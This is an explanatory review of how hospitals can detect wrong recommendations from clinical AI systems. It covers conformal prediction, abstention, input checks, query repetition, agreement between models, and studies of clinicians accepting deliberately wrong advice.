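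These were multiple-choice questions, and a hospital usually can't retrain a commercial model. But before relying on a threshold, it can check how well the confidence scores separate correct from incorrect output for each case type. This check requires many cases above the threshold. If 50 cases pass and 48 are right, the observed accuracy is 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 87% to 99%. Very strict thresholds are the hardest to verify because so few cases pass them.

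### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of options. It adjusts the size of the set so that, for a chosen share of patients, the set contains the right option. That share is the coverage. For 90% coverage, the simplest version works like this:

1. Collect n adjudicated cases that played no part in building the system.
2. For each case, subtract the probability the system gave to the right option from 1. A high score means that the system gave the right option little chance.
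3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This score is the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of each option, and include every option for which the result is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 cases, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the system assigns 60% to chemotherapy, 25% to surgery, 10% to surveillance and 5% to further tests for a patient, the set contains chemotherapy and surgery.

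The method works because the score of a new patient from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere when added to the 99 old scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right option. This holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, though bad probabilities lead to large sets.

A prediction set with several options is a useful flag because it shows that the system couldn't narrow the case to one. A set with one option can be wrong much more often than the system's overall coverage suggests. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an example with two possible diagnoses. One system might return the right diagnosis alone for 80% of patients, the wrong one alone for 10%, and both for 10%. Another might return both for 90% and the wrong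 one alone for 10%. Both systems have 90% coverage, but every single-option answer from the second is wrong.

The guarantee also applies only to patients as a whole. Suppose the hospital tests a system on 1,000 cases:

| Case type | Cases | Sets that include the right option | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 840 | 93.3% |
| Rare | 100 | 60 | 60.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90.0% |

The system meets its target exactly, but 40 of the 100 rare cases get a set without the right option. Common cases make up most of the sorted list, so they largely determine the cut-off. Mehrtens and colleagues saw this pattern in a test on seven kinds of skin lesion. Coverage was higher than promised for harmless moles and lower than promised for the other six kinds, including melanoma.

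Overall coverage can also change when the mix of patients changes, even if coverage within each group stays the same. If the rare type grew to 300 of every 1,000 patients, overall coverage would fall to 83.3%. Moving to another hospital can also lower coverage. When Mehrtens and colleagues applied a tumor detector to tissue images from clinics outside its training data, coverage fell below the target. Recalculating the cut-off with 1,000 images from those clinics restored coverage.

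### Calibrating each case type separately

The obvious remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each case type, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof, applying the same ranking argument within one group. The rare patients above would then get 90% coverage, but with larger prediction sets. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), which uses hospital records, notes that methods aimed at finer groups often return sets too large to be informative.

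Each group also needs at least 9 cases for 90% coverage and at least 19 for 95% coverage. With 8 cases and a 90% target, k is 9, and since there is no ninth score, the only safe set is one that includes every option.

These minimums guarantee coverage only on average across possible calibration samples, and a hospital has just one. With 9 cases, about one sample in twenty gives a cut-off that covers fewer than 72% of later patients. The 72% rises to 80% with 30 cases and 85% with 100. The exact formula also matters in small groups. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets each group's cut-off without adding 1 to n, which would reduce average coverage in a group of 30 from 90% to 87%.

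Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, show how far coverage can fall when a cut-off is calculated from a small group. They forecast test results in two groups of people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Here the method returns a range of values instead of a set of options, but it calculates the cut-off in the same way. For patients with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease, the pooled cut-off gave 95.6% coverage against a target of 95%. Separate cut-offs for these patients gave 57.8%, because each was calculated from only a handful of people.

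Neither method reached the 90% coverage target for patients with more severe dementia. Coverage was 82.5% with the pooled cut-off and 77.5% with a separate cut-off for this group. The pooled cut-off was too tight for these patients because they had large forecasting errors more often than the rest, and collecting data from more of the other patients would not have loosened it.

Zhong and colleagues report that coverage fell below the target for the highest-risk group in 57 of 68 checks. In their abstract, they attribute all 57 failures to the pooled cut-off, but their detailed results suggest that some came from separate cut-offs. The shortfall was mainly in patients with genetic risk or severe disease, whose coverage was about 6 percentage points too low on average. Groups defined by age, sex, education or race reached the target on average, but patients over 80 and those with little schooling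 did not.

The repair reuses patients across several rounds of calibration to enlarge each group, and keeps each group's cut-off at or above the pooled one. This raised coverage for patients with two copies of APOE4 to 93.3%, with ranges about 1.6 times as wide as the standard pooled ones. Until a case type has plenty of cases, a hospital can easily apply the second part of the repair by calculating both that type's cut-off and the pooled one, then using whichever admits more options.

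### Abstention that widens gaps between groups

Withholding the least confident answers usually raises overall accuracy, but accuracy for some groups can improve little or even fall. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one, the models' task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet.

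Suppose such a model is right for 50 of 100 patients in this group. It assigns high confidence to 40 of its 50 wrong answers, because it detects no tube, and to only 20 of its 50 right ones. If the hospital withholds the other 40 answers, 60 remain, and 20 of these are right. Accuracy in this group falls from 50% to 33%, even if it rises for all other patients.

In the X-ray test, accuracy for the worst-off group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the model abstained more. In a test on photographs of faces, it fell steadily. In a test on pairs of sentences, every group improved, but by different amounts. When the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) found a similar split in predictions of patients' medical expenses. More abstention improved the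 predictions for women, the larger group, and worsened them for men.

Receiving fewer recommendations can also disadvantage a group of patients. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups, so clinicians decide unaided more often for those patients. This does no harm if the clinicians perform better than the software in such cases, which a hospital can check by measuring both.

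Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group once they had trained the model to be about equally accurate for all of them. A hospital that only buys software can't train the model this way, but it can draw up a separate table of thresholds, answers and accuracy for each case type. If accuracy for one type doesn't rise with the threshold, confidence scores don't help flag errors in it, and the hospital should rely on other signals or switch the recommender off for those cases.

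### Checking the input

Some recommendations are doubtful before the system produces them, because the patient's data are incomplete or impossible, or because the patient is unlike those the system was built on. A language model can't be relied on to detect these problems. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to their questions that the clinical details might be insufficient, GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 90.9% to 89.5%, but this is weak evidence because the questions still contained everything needed to answer them. The test with the right answer removed provides stronger evidence, since even the best model abstained in fewer than 40% of cases.

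Fixed rules are more dependable. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a program that recommends drug combinations for ovarian cancer. The program accepts only stages I to IV and a valid entry for tumor status, and it limits recommendations to patients aged 18 to 90 who can still look after themselves. A second version, for simulated patients, checks that vital signs are plausible. In that version, a very low oxygen level triggers a cautious default and a request for an expert.

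A hospital can write similar rules for each case type, starting with the facts needed to choose a treatment. A rule might block any recommendation for a drug that the kidneys clear until the record contains a recent kidney test. Rules should also distinguish "no known allergies" from an empty allergy field, which may only mean that nobody asked. These rules can't catch a plausible but wrong value, such as another patient's normal kidney result, or a missing fact that nobody thought to require.

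Unfamiliar patients are harder to detect, because a check on each value separately can miss an unusual combination. A 25-year-old man with breast cancer has an ordinary age, sex and diagnosis, but the system's training data may include no one with all three. One solution is to measure how much a new patient differs from the most similar earlier patients, and to flag anyone who differs more than, say, 99% of past cases did. A hospital using a commercial language model doesn't know what the training data contained, but it can still compare new patients with its own adjudicated cases. This at least shows whether the accuracy measured on those cases applies to the new patients.

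Qin and colleagues use two further checks. The program considers only treatments that doctors have given often enough to similar patients, which guards against bizarre proposals but excludes good new drugs. It also contains five networks, trained separately on the same data, and flags a case when their estimates of a treatment's benefit differ too much. These estimates should differ most where the data are sparse.

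This method flagged 13.1% of the simulated cases and 39.9% of the ovarian cancer cases. These rates measure only the expert's workload. Qin and colleagues present the low rates as a sign that the program picks out the ambiguous cases accurately, but the study doesn't report how many flagged recommendations were wrong or how many wrong ones were not flagged. The expert who received the flagged cases was also a computer model.

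### Repeating the query

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same case can produce different recommendations. Jo and colleagues measured how often this happens in their September 2026 study of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer. This is the study cited earlier, in which the board mostly chose chemotherapy. For each of the 107 cases, the four models received only the information available before the board met, and chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, surveillance and further evaluation.

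They submitted every case to every model four times through the ordinary web versions between November 2025 and May 2026. Each query went into a new session with memory and web search turned off, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats that differed from the first answer | 30.2% | 22.7% | 12.8% | 28.0% |
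| Agreement between any two runs | 67.8% | 74.5% | 87.1% | 74.0% |
| Kappa between runs | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| First answer matched the board | 78 of 107 (72.9%) | 73 of 107 (68.2%) | 72 of 107 (67.3%) | 52 of 107 (48.6%) |
| Most frequent answer matched the board | 70 of 101 (69.3%) | 66 of 97 (68.0%) | 76 of 102 (74.5%) | 65 of 98 (66.3%) |
| Average match over the four runs | 64.3% | 62.9% | 72.4% | 59.3% |

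When GPT-4o's answer changed, as it did in nearly a third of the repeats, it switched to a different kind of treatment rather than rewording the same one.

The instability also changed which model looked best. GPT-4o agreed with the board most often when only first answers were counted, but Gemini did when each model's most frequent answer was used. GPT-4o's first run was much better than its average, while Gemini's was the worst of its four. Many concordance studies query each model only once, so some of their rankings may be partly due to luck.

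The first answer is what a clinician gets from a single query, while the most frequent answer better reflects what the model tends to recommend. But the figures for most frequent answers leave out 5 to 10 cases per model in which no single answer was most frequent, and these are among the least stable cases. Counting them as disagreements lowers Gemini's agreement rate from 74.5% to 71.0% and GPT-4o's from 69.3% to 65.4%, so Gemini still leads.

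Claude matched the board in 52 cases in the first run and in an average of about 67 in the other three, a large difference for chance alone. Jo and colleagues didn't log the exact query dates, and a web service can change without notice, so part of the variation may come from changes to the service.

Jo and colleagues did not test whether the unstable answers are also the wrong ones, which is what matters most to a clinician. There is probably some connection, since two different answers can't both match the board. But a hospital would have to calculate the recall and precision of this signal from its own cases.

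A stable answer can be wrong, since a model that recommended chemotherapy to everyone would be perfectly stable. Gemini's published totals imply that it gave the same answer all four times in at least 81 of the 107 cases, and that it disagreed with the board in at least 5 of those. The number of stable disagreements is probably higher, because the minimum of 5 holds only if the most frequent answer disagreed with the board in every unstable case that had one. The board may have been wrong in some of the stable disagreements, but repeating the query would not have flagged any of them.

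Repeating a query a few times can miss instability. If a model recommends one treatment in 80% of runs and another in 20%, two runs will agree 68% of the time, and four runs will all agree 41% of the time. Software can run the query ten times in the background with less effort than a clinician needs to run it twice.

Some systems always give the same output for the same input, and a developer can set a language model to behave almost that way. Repeating a query then no longer produces the differences that could flag a doubtful answer, though the answers are no better. The alternative is to change the input slightly, for example by listing the findings in a different order, and see whether the recommendation changes.

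A more revealing test is to remove evidence that should matter. When Senoglu and colleagues replaced the images with black rectangles, the models still described what the images supposedly showed. Given one of these rectangles, MedGemma described a retinal photograph with no obvious signs of disease. If a recommendation for surgery stays the same after someone deletes the scan report, the scan probably had little influence on it. Byun and colleagues added a signal of this kind to the confidence scores of their eight models, and average discrimination improved by 5.3 percentage points, though it didn't improve for a few models and types of question.

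The explanation that comes with an answer cannot replace these tests. In four cases that Jo and colleagues examined closely, the models' reasoning was fluent and clinically phrased whether or not the recommendation matched the board's.

### Asking a second model

Agreement between two models is much harder to interpret than disagreement. If the models recommend different treatments and only one treatment is right, at least one model is wrong. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look again, although it doesn't show which recommendation, if either, is right.

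The 17 cases in which all four models' first answers differed from the board's show why. If the models had disagreed with the board independently of one another, the match rates above imply only one or two such cases. The table gives numbers for the pattern described earlier in recurrent disease, pancreatic tumors and low consensus, and adds whether surgeons could remove the tumor. The counts for disease status, tumor site and board consensus follow from the published odds ratios.

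| Kind of case | All four models differed from the board |
|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Recurrent or already on treatment | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Bile duct | 7 of 71 (10%) |
| Pancreas | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| High consensus on the board | 11 of 88 (13%) |
| Moderate consensus | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Low consensus | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Tumor that surgeons could not remove | 0 of 31 (0%) |
| Tumor that they could or might remove | 17 of 76 (22%) |

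The last two rows make sense, since there is little to disagree about when surgeons can't remove a tumor. Where removal was possible, someone had to judge whether and when to operate. Part of the disagreement was only about the order of treatment, because the study classified each plan by its first step. A model that proposed chemotherapy followed by surgery counted as disagreeing with a board that chose to operate immediately.

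Nobody adjudicated the 17 cases, so the models may have been right in some of them. Low consensus suggests that the board found a few of them difficult. The study doesn't report how often the four models gave the same alternative, but the clustering still shows that a second, third or fourth model isn't a fully independent check.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer when the models tend to err on the same cases. Suppose four models each choose between two options and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 99.6% of the time. But if one case in ten causes all four to err, and their errors in the other cases are independent and just frequent enough to keep each model at 80%, a unanimous answer is right only 85% of the time, slightly better than one model alone.

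Adding more models would make unanimous answers even less reliable. With ten models, a unanimous answer would be right 73% of the time. Ten models seldom all agree on an ordinary case, because at least one usually gets it wrong, but they always agree on a case that leads them all to the same wrong answer. Such cases therefore make up a larger share of the unanimous ones as models are added.

Two models can make the same error for some of the reasons a clinician and a model can, such as a gap in the case summary. They also learn from much of the same literature, which may itself be faulty. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, describe how databases can disagree about whether a genetic variant is harmful, and how these conflicts carry over into the recommendations of systems that use them. They doubt that better language models will resolve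 this, because a better model may retrieve and summarize the same conflicting evidence. Qin and colleagues' five networks are even more closely related, since they learned from identical records and differ only in their random starting points.

A second model is most useful when its training data and input differ from those of the first. A rule-based program that reads the laboratory results directly may catch an error that a second chatbot, reading the same summary as the first, would repeat. To choose a pair, the hospital should count how often both models are wrong on the same adjudicated cases, as it would for a model and a clinician.

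### Matching signals to errors

The signals overlap, so a hospital should test them together on adjudicated cases and count how many errors each one flags that the others miss. It can run the input checks first, because they take almost no effort and there is no point repeating a query based on faulty data. The table shows roughly what each signal can catch. The errors in the last column are the hardest to catch, and only a check against something outside the models can catch them reliably.

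| Signal | Missing or impossible data | Patient unlike earlier ones | Close call between options | Same wrong answer on every run | Wrong answer shared by several models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Seldom | Sometimes | Often, if discrimination is good | Only if confidence is low | Only if confidence is low |
| Conformal set | Seldom | Unreliable, because the guarantee no longer holds | Yes, by returning several options | Only if the set has several options | Only if the set has several options |
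| Input checks | Yes, if a rule covers the item | Sometimes | No | Only if the input caused it | Only if the input caused it |
| Repeated queries | Seldom | Sometimes | Often | No, unless the input is changed | No, unless the input is changed |
| Second model | Seldom, if it gets the same data | Sometimes | Often | Yes, if the second model gets it right | No |

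## Checking a recommendation by hand, and how often clinicians catch the wrong ones

When several models share an error, a clinician can still catch it by comparing the recommendation with the patient's record. Researchers have measured how often this happens by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. The results vary widely by task, and in several of the experiments clinicians missed at least half of the errors.

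### Experiments with wrong advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians in the United States, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. Each clinician decided five cases alone and twelve with a recommendation, which was right in eight cases and wrong in four. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 alone, 0.384 with right recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones. Only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant.

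Wrong recommendations lowered the score about twice as much as right ones raised it, but there were half as many of them, so the two effects cancelled out. Clinicians averaged 0.356 over all the cases with advice, whereas taking the first recommendation every time would have scored 0.667. They therefore lost far more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The study made it hard to learn which models to trust, because each recommendation was labelled as coming from a different model. Clinicians who use one system every day might do better.

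Wrong advice did much more damage in a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

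Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested CORONET, a tool that recommends whether to admit or discharge a cancer patient with COVID-19. CORONET considers only the severity of the COVID-19, and the researchers wrote two of their ten cases so that it would recommend discharge for a patient who needed admission for another reason. One patient, Daniel, had received chemotherapy for lymphoma three days earlier and had developed tumor lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release substances that can damage the kidneys. Of the 23 healthcare professionals, 15 discharged him. Eleven discharged the other patient, Christine, who needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy.

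When CORONET was right, nearly 90% of participants made the correct decision. But nobody decided Daniel's or Christine's case without the tool, so some participants might have discharged these two patients even without it. Nine of the 23 participants also hurried, spending less than six minutes on all ten patients.

Language models can mislead physicians who have had training in their use. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial mentioned earlier, randomized 44 physicians in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of instruction in AI. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. The second group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for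 the first. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, physicians in the second group still reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The comparison overstates the harm from wrong advice relative to working alone, because the first group had good advice.

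Clinicians miss such errors in practice too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to treat the rhythm or prevent clots.

A recommender can help on average even if its users miss many of its errors, as long as the errors are rare. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions with real patients but did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

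### Separating skill from a tendency to accept

Clinicians may accept a wrong recommendation because they can't tell it from a right one, or because they accept almost everything. The pilot study mentioned earlier, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, has enough data to separate these explanations. Its 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 10 right and 11 wrong. They accepted 568 of 680 right recommendations (84%) and 374 of 748 wrong ones (50%). The study counted the other 112 right recommendations as rejected, although in 26 of these cases the participant recorded no answer within the 45 seconds allowed.

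Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, treats each recommendation as making an impression of plausibility. Right recommendations seem more plausible on average, and a clinician accepts any that exceed a personal cut-off. If the impressions of right and wrong recommendations follow bell curves of equal width, skill is the distance between the two curves:

skill (d′) = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

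The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Skill in the pilot was therefore about 1. A clinician with a skill of 0 can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and a clinician with a skill of 3 and a neutral cut-off would judge 93% of recommendations correctly.

The table shows how someone with the pilot's level of skill would perform at different cut-offs. The last column assumes a recommender that is right 90% of the time, rather than 48% as in the pilot.

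| Cut-off | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct judgments in the pilot | Correct judgments if 90% of recommendations are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, as observed | 84% | 50% | 66% | 80% |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Strict | 38% | 10% | 65% | 43% |

Telling these participants to be more skeptical would have caught more errors, but it would also have made them reject more good advice. To catch 90% of the wrong recommendations, they would have had to reject 62% of the right ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they would have to get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. When a recommender is usually right, a lenient standard for accepting its recommendations is sensible unless accepting a wrong one does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

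The estimate is rough. Leaving out the unrecorded answers raises it from 0.98 to 1.08, and pooling people with different cut-offs tends to understate a typical person's skill. Feedback after every case did not obviously help the participants. They accepted 41% of the first wrong recommendations they saw and 50% of wrong recommendations overall, though the cases differed.

By contrast, the dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested rejected most advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong. A hospital that measures only how often its clinicians accept wrong recommendations could mistake this habit for vigilance.

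### Whether acceptance rates describe reliance

An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives some support to the earlier objection that clinicians often adopt part of a recommendation. Counts of acceptances and rejections leave out these partial adoptions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Five experts had rated every option, and only the top-rated ones counted as optimal.

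One group of physicians saw a single treatment recommended by an AI system that was often wrong in these cases. They chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, while always following the system would have been optimal 31.8% of the time. Much of that difference came from the physicians' own knowledge, since physicians chose optimally in 47.1% of cases without any advice. The advice's effect is better measured by the gain of 9 percentage points over unaided physicians, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.077).

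Poor advice may still have helped some physicians. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of physicians who saw it chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different use of vasopressors, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians (P = 0.09). These neighboring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation and suggest that the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. Counting only whether physicians followed the advice would classify all these decisions as rejections.

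But physicians can choose a plan close to the advice without being influenced by it. Across all cases, with good and poor advice, they chose neighboring plans about 33% of the time whether or not they saw the recommendation. Physicians who saw it chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so some physicians did over-rely on it in the ordinary sense.

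Two other groups saw less direct advice. Those shown two or three options to consider chose optimally 47.9% of the time, about as often as unaided physicians, and tended to choose the listed options whether they were good or bad. Those shown options to avoid chose optimally 42.9% of the time and tended to avoid good treatments that the system had wrongly listed. A list of options from a weak recommender may therefore mislead physicians even if the hospital uses it for information only.

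In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini measured reliance by recording each clinician's answer before and after the advice. They combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals interpreted scans, electrocardiograms or endoscopy videos, mostly with simulated advice that was right about 80% of the time. When the advice contradicted them, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time. If their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they were roughly twice as likely to keep the mistake as to correct it. They seldom gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Specialists reading spinal X-rays, by contrast, readily accepted corrections, but there were only seven of them.

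They also propose a single score for appropriate reliance, which averaged 0.28 over the six studies. When the clinician and the software are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises, so a score of 0.28 does not mean that clinicians relied wrongly on the advice in 72% of cases. Suppose both are right in 60 of 100 cases, exactly one is right in 35, and both are wrong in 5. A clinician who resolves all 35 disagreements correctly is right in 95 cases. But if their confidence rises in only 10 of the 60 cases where both were right, and never falls in the 5 where both were wrong, the score is 0.45.

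The objection to acceptance rates is sound, but it does not invalidate the experiments with wrong advice, because the studies of antidepressants, mammograms and language models scored clinicians' final decisions, not whether they had accepted the advice. For CORONET, the choice was between only two options. When a recommendation has several parts, a hospital can score the clinician's decisions before and after the advice against the same reference standard. Partial adoption then counts as help if the decision improved and as harm if it got worse. As a comparison, some clinicians should decide twice without advice, because a second look alone may improve a decision.

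### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

In the CORONET study, 20 of the 23 participants wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation. For the last five patients, the tool displayed a chart of these features and a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes. Fewer participants followed the wrong advice for Christine, who was among these five, than for Daniel, who was not. But the two cases differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the reason. Thirteen participants said the explanations had not changed their understanding of when and why the tool goes wrong, and a few said they understood this less.

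The chart of features could not have revealed the error in either case, because it showed the weight of each fact CORONET had used, and CORONET had not used the complications of chemotherapy. Such a chart can accurately show how a system used its inputs even when those inputs leave out something important.

Explanations may also make clinicians less careful when they already agree with a recommendation. Participants who agreed with CORONET took a median of 38 seconds per case with an explanation and 48 seconds without one. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, but that difference was not significant. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to what supports their existing opinion. But the explanations always came in the second half, when participants may have sped up through practice or boredom.

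In the antidepressant study, Jacobs and colleagues tested wrong recommendations with several kinds of explanation. Clinicians scored 0.298 with no explanation, 0.262 when the screen highlighted four facts from the patient's history, and 0.327 when it gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Only the score with highlighted facts was significantly below the 0.357 clinicians scored unaided. The explanations did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't establish that rules are safer than highlighted facts. None of the explanations significantly improved decisions when the recommendation was right.

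A language model can explain a wrong recommendation as fluently as a right one. A convincing rationale is evidence for a recommendation only if right recommendations come with one more often than wrong ones do. Suppose the odds that a recommendation is right are 4 to 1, and that 95% of right recommendations and 90% of wrong ones come with a convincing rationale. Reading such a rationale should raise the odds only to about 4.2 to 1.

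*Artificial Intelligence in Relation to Accurate Information and Tasks in Gynecologic Oncology* reports that ChatGPT-4 answered 85% of more than 1,900 neurology exam questions correctly and used confident language whether it was right or wrong. In *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, the same model beat the average physician on multiple-choice questions about eye disease, but 42% of its prose answers contained incorrect reasoning and 42% left out relevant information. Newer models probably reason better, but they are also more fluent. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that fluent language makes clinicians more likely to accept errors, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

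A rationale is still useful as a list of claims that a clinician can check.

### A procedure for checking one recommendation

1. Before looking at the recommendation, write down a provisional decision and the main reason for it.
2. Compare the two decisions part by part, for example by drug, dose and timing.
3. Check each fact on which the recommendation depends against the patient's chart.
4. Look for important facts about the patient that the system did not receive or does not use.
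5. Name a finding that would reverse the recommendation, and find out whether the patient has it.
6. If the disagreement remains, ask a colleague who has not seen the recommendation.

The evidence for writing down a decision first is mixed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the 2026 version of a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether 70 physicians did better on written diagnostic cases if they saw a model's analysis before or after answering alone. Those who answered alone first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%, but they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

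This result counts against the step, but the trial didn't test whether physicians catch errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored higher than the physicians did, so deferring to it usually did little harm. Physicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the model, which then often repeated them. The procedure avoids this by keeping the provisional decision out of the query.

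Writing down a decision before seeing the advice also lets clinicians check what the advice changed. Among the physicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it. Those 12 cases could be identified only by comparison with the first answers.

Comparing decisions part by part makes sense because clinicians may accept one part of a recommendation and change another. In the sepsis experiment, physicians tended to accept the recommended fluids but adjust the vasopressors. A clinician who records only overall agreement or disagreement may overlook a wrong dose or a useful part of the recommendation. If the two decisions match in every part, the clinician can usually stop there, but should still check the facts when a mistake would be serious, because both decisions may depend on the same wrong entry.

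The argument for checking facts against the chart rests on incidents, and the experiments above did not test this step separately. The case report *Artificial Intelligence* describes a medical team that asked a language model about a patient at risk of blood clots. The patient was on a low, preventive dose of a blood thinner, but nobody had given the model this information. The model cited studies of patients on full treatment doses. The team concluded that the current treatment should continue and that the patient did not need a filter in the large vein that returns blood to the heart. Consultants then noticed that the patient's dose did not match the doses in the studies.

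The team could have caught this by listing what the cited studies assumed about their patients and comparing each item with the medication record. The clinician should use the original record for this comparison rather than the summary given to the model, because rereading the summary won't reveal what it omits or gets wrong. The clinician should also note any facts that the chart neither confirms nor contradicts, since the model may have assumed them.

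Daniel's case shows why the clinician must also look for what the system left out. Every fact CORONET used could have been accurate, so checking those facts would not have revealed the problem. The clinician had to notice that Daniel had received chemotherapy three days earlier and that CORONET does not consider its complications. Clinicians can look for such omissions by going through the patient's other diagnoses, recent treatments, current drugs, allergies and pending results, and asking which of them the system took into account. The two CORONET cases show that clinicians often miss such omissions, but they do not show how many more clinicians would catch by checking this way.

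Naming a finding that would reverse the recommendation helps the clinician search for evidence against it. For Daniel, the clinician would ask what could make it unsafe to send him home even with mild COVID-19, and would then check his blood tests and kidney function. In the colon cancer case described earlier, the board looked for such evidence when it repeated the kidney test that had led Watson to rule out a regimen.

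The evidence for this step is indirect. In the sepsis experiment, seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case or reassess it, which is what this step is meant to prompt. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, all the physicians listed findings for and against each diagnosis, whichever order they worked in, so the trial can't show whether listing them helps.

The blood thinner case, in which the consultants caught the error, supports asking a colleague. So does the earlier calculation that a third opinion helps most when the clinician and the recommender are about equally accurate. The colleague should receive the patient's record and the question, and give an opinion before hearing either answer. If the colleague and the clinician still disagree afterwards, the clinician can explain the exact point in dispute, such as whether a kidney problem is temporary.

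### Time and expertise

Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took about a minute longer per case when they answered before seeing the model's analysis (688 seconds on average) than when they saw it first (631 seconds). The difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, which raised it from 57 seconds to 92. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the time clinicians spent with and without language models. It found an average increase of 0.4 minutes with the models, but the interval ran from 4.2 minutes saved to 5.0 minutes lost, so the overall effect on time is still unknown.

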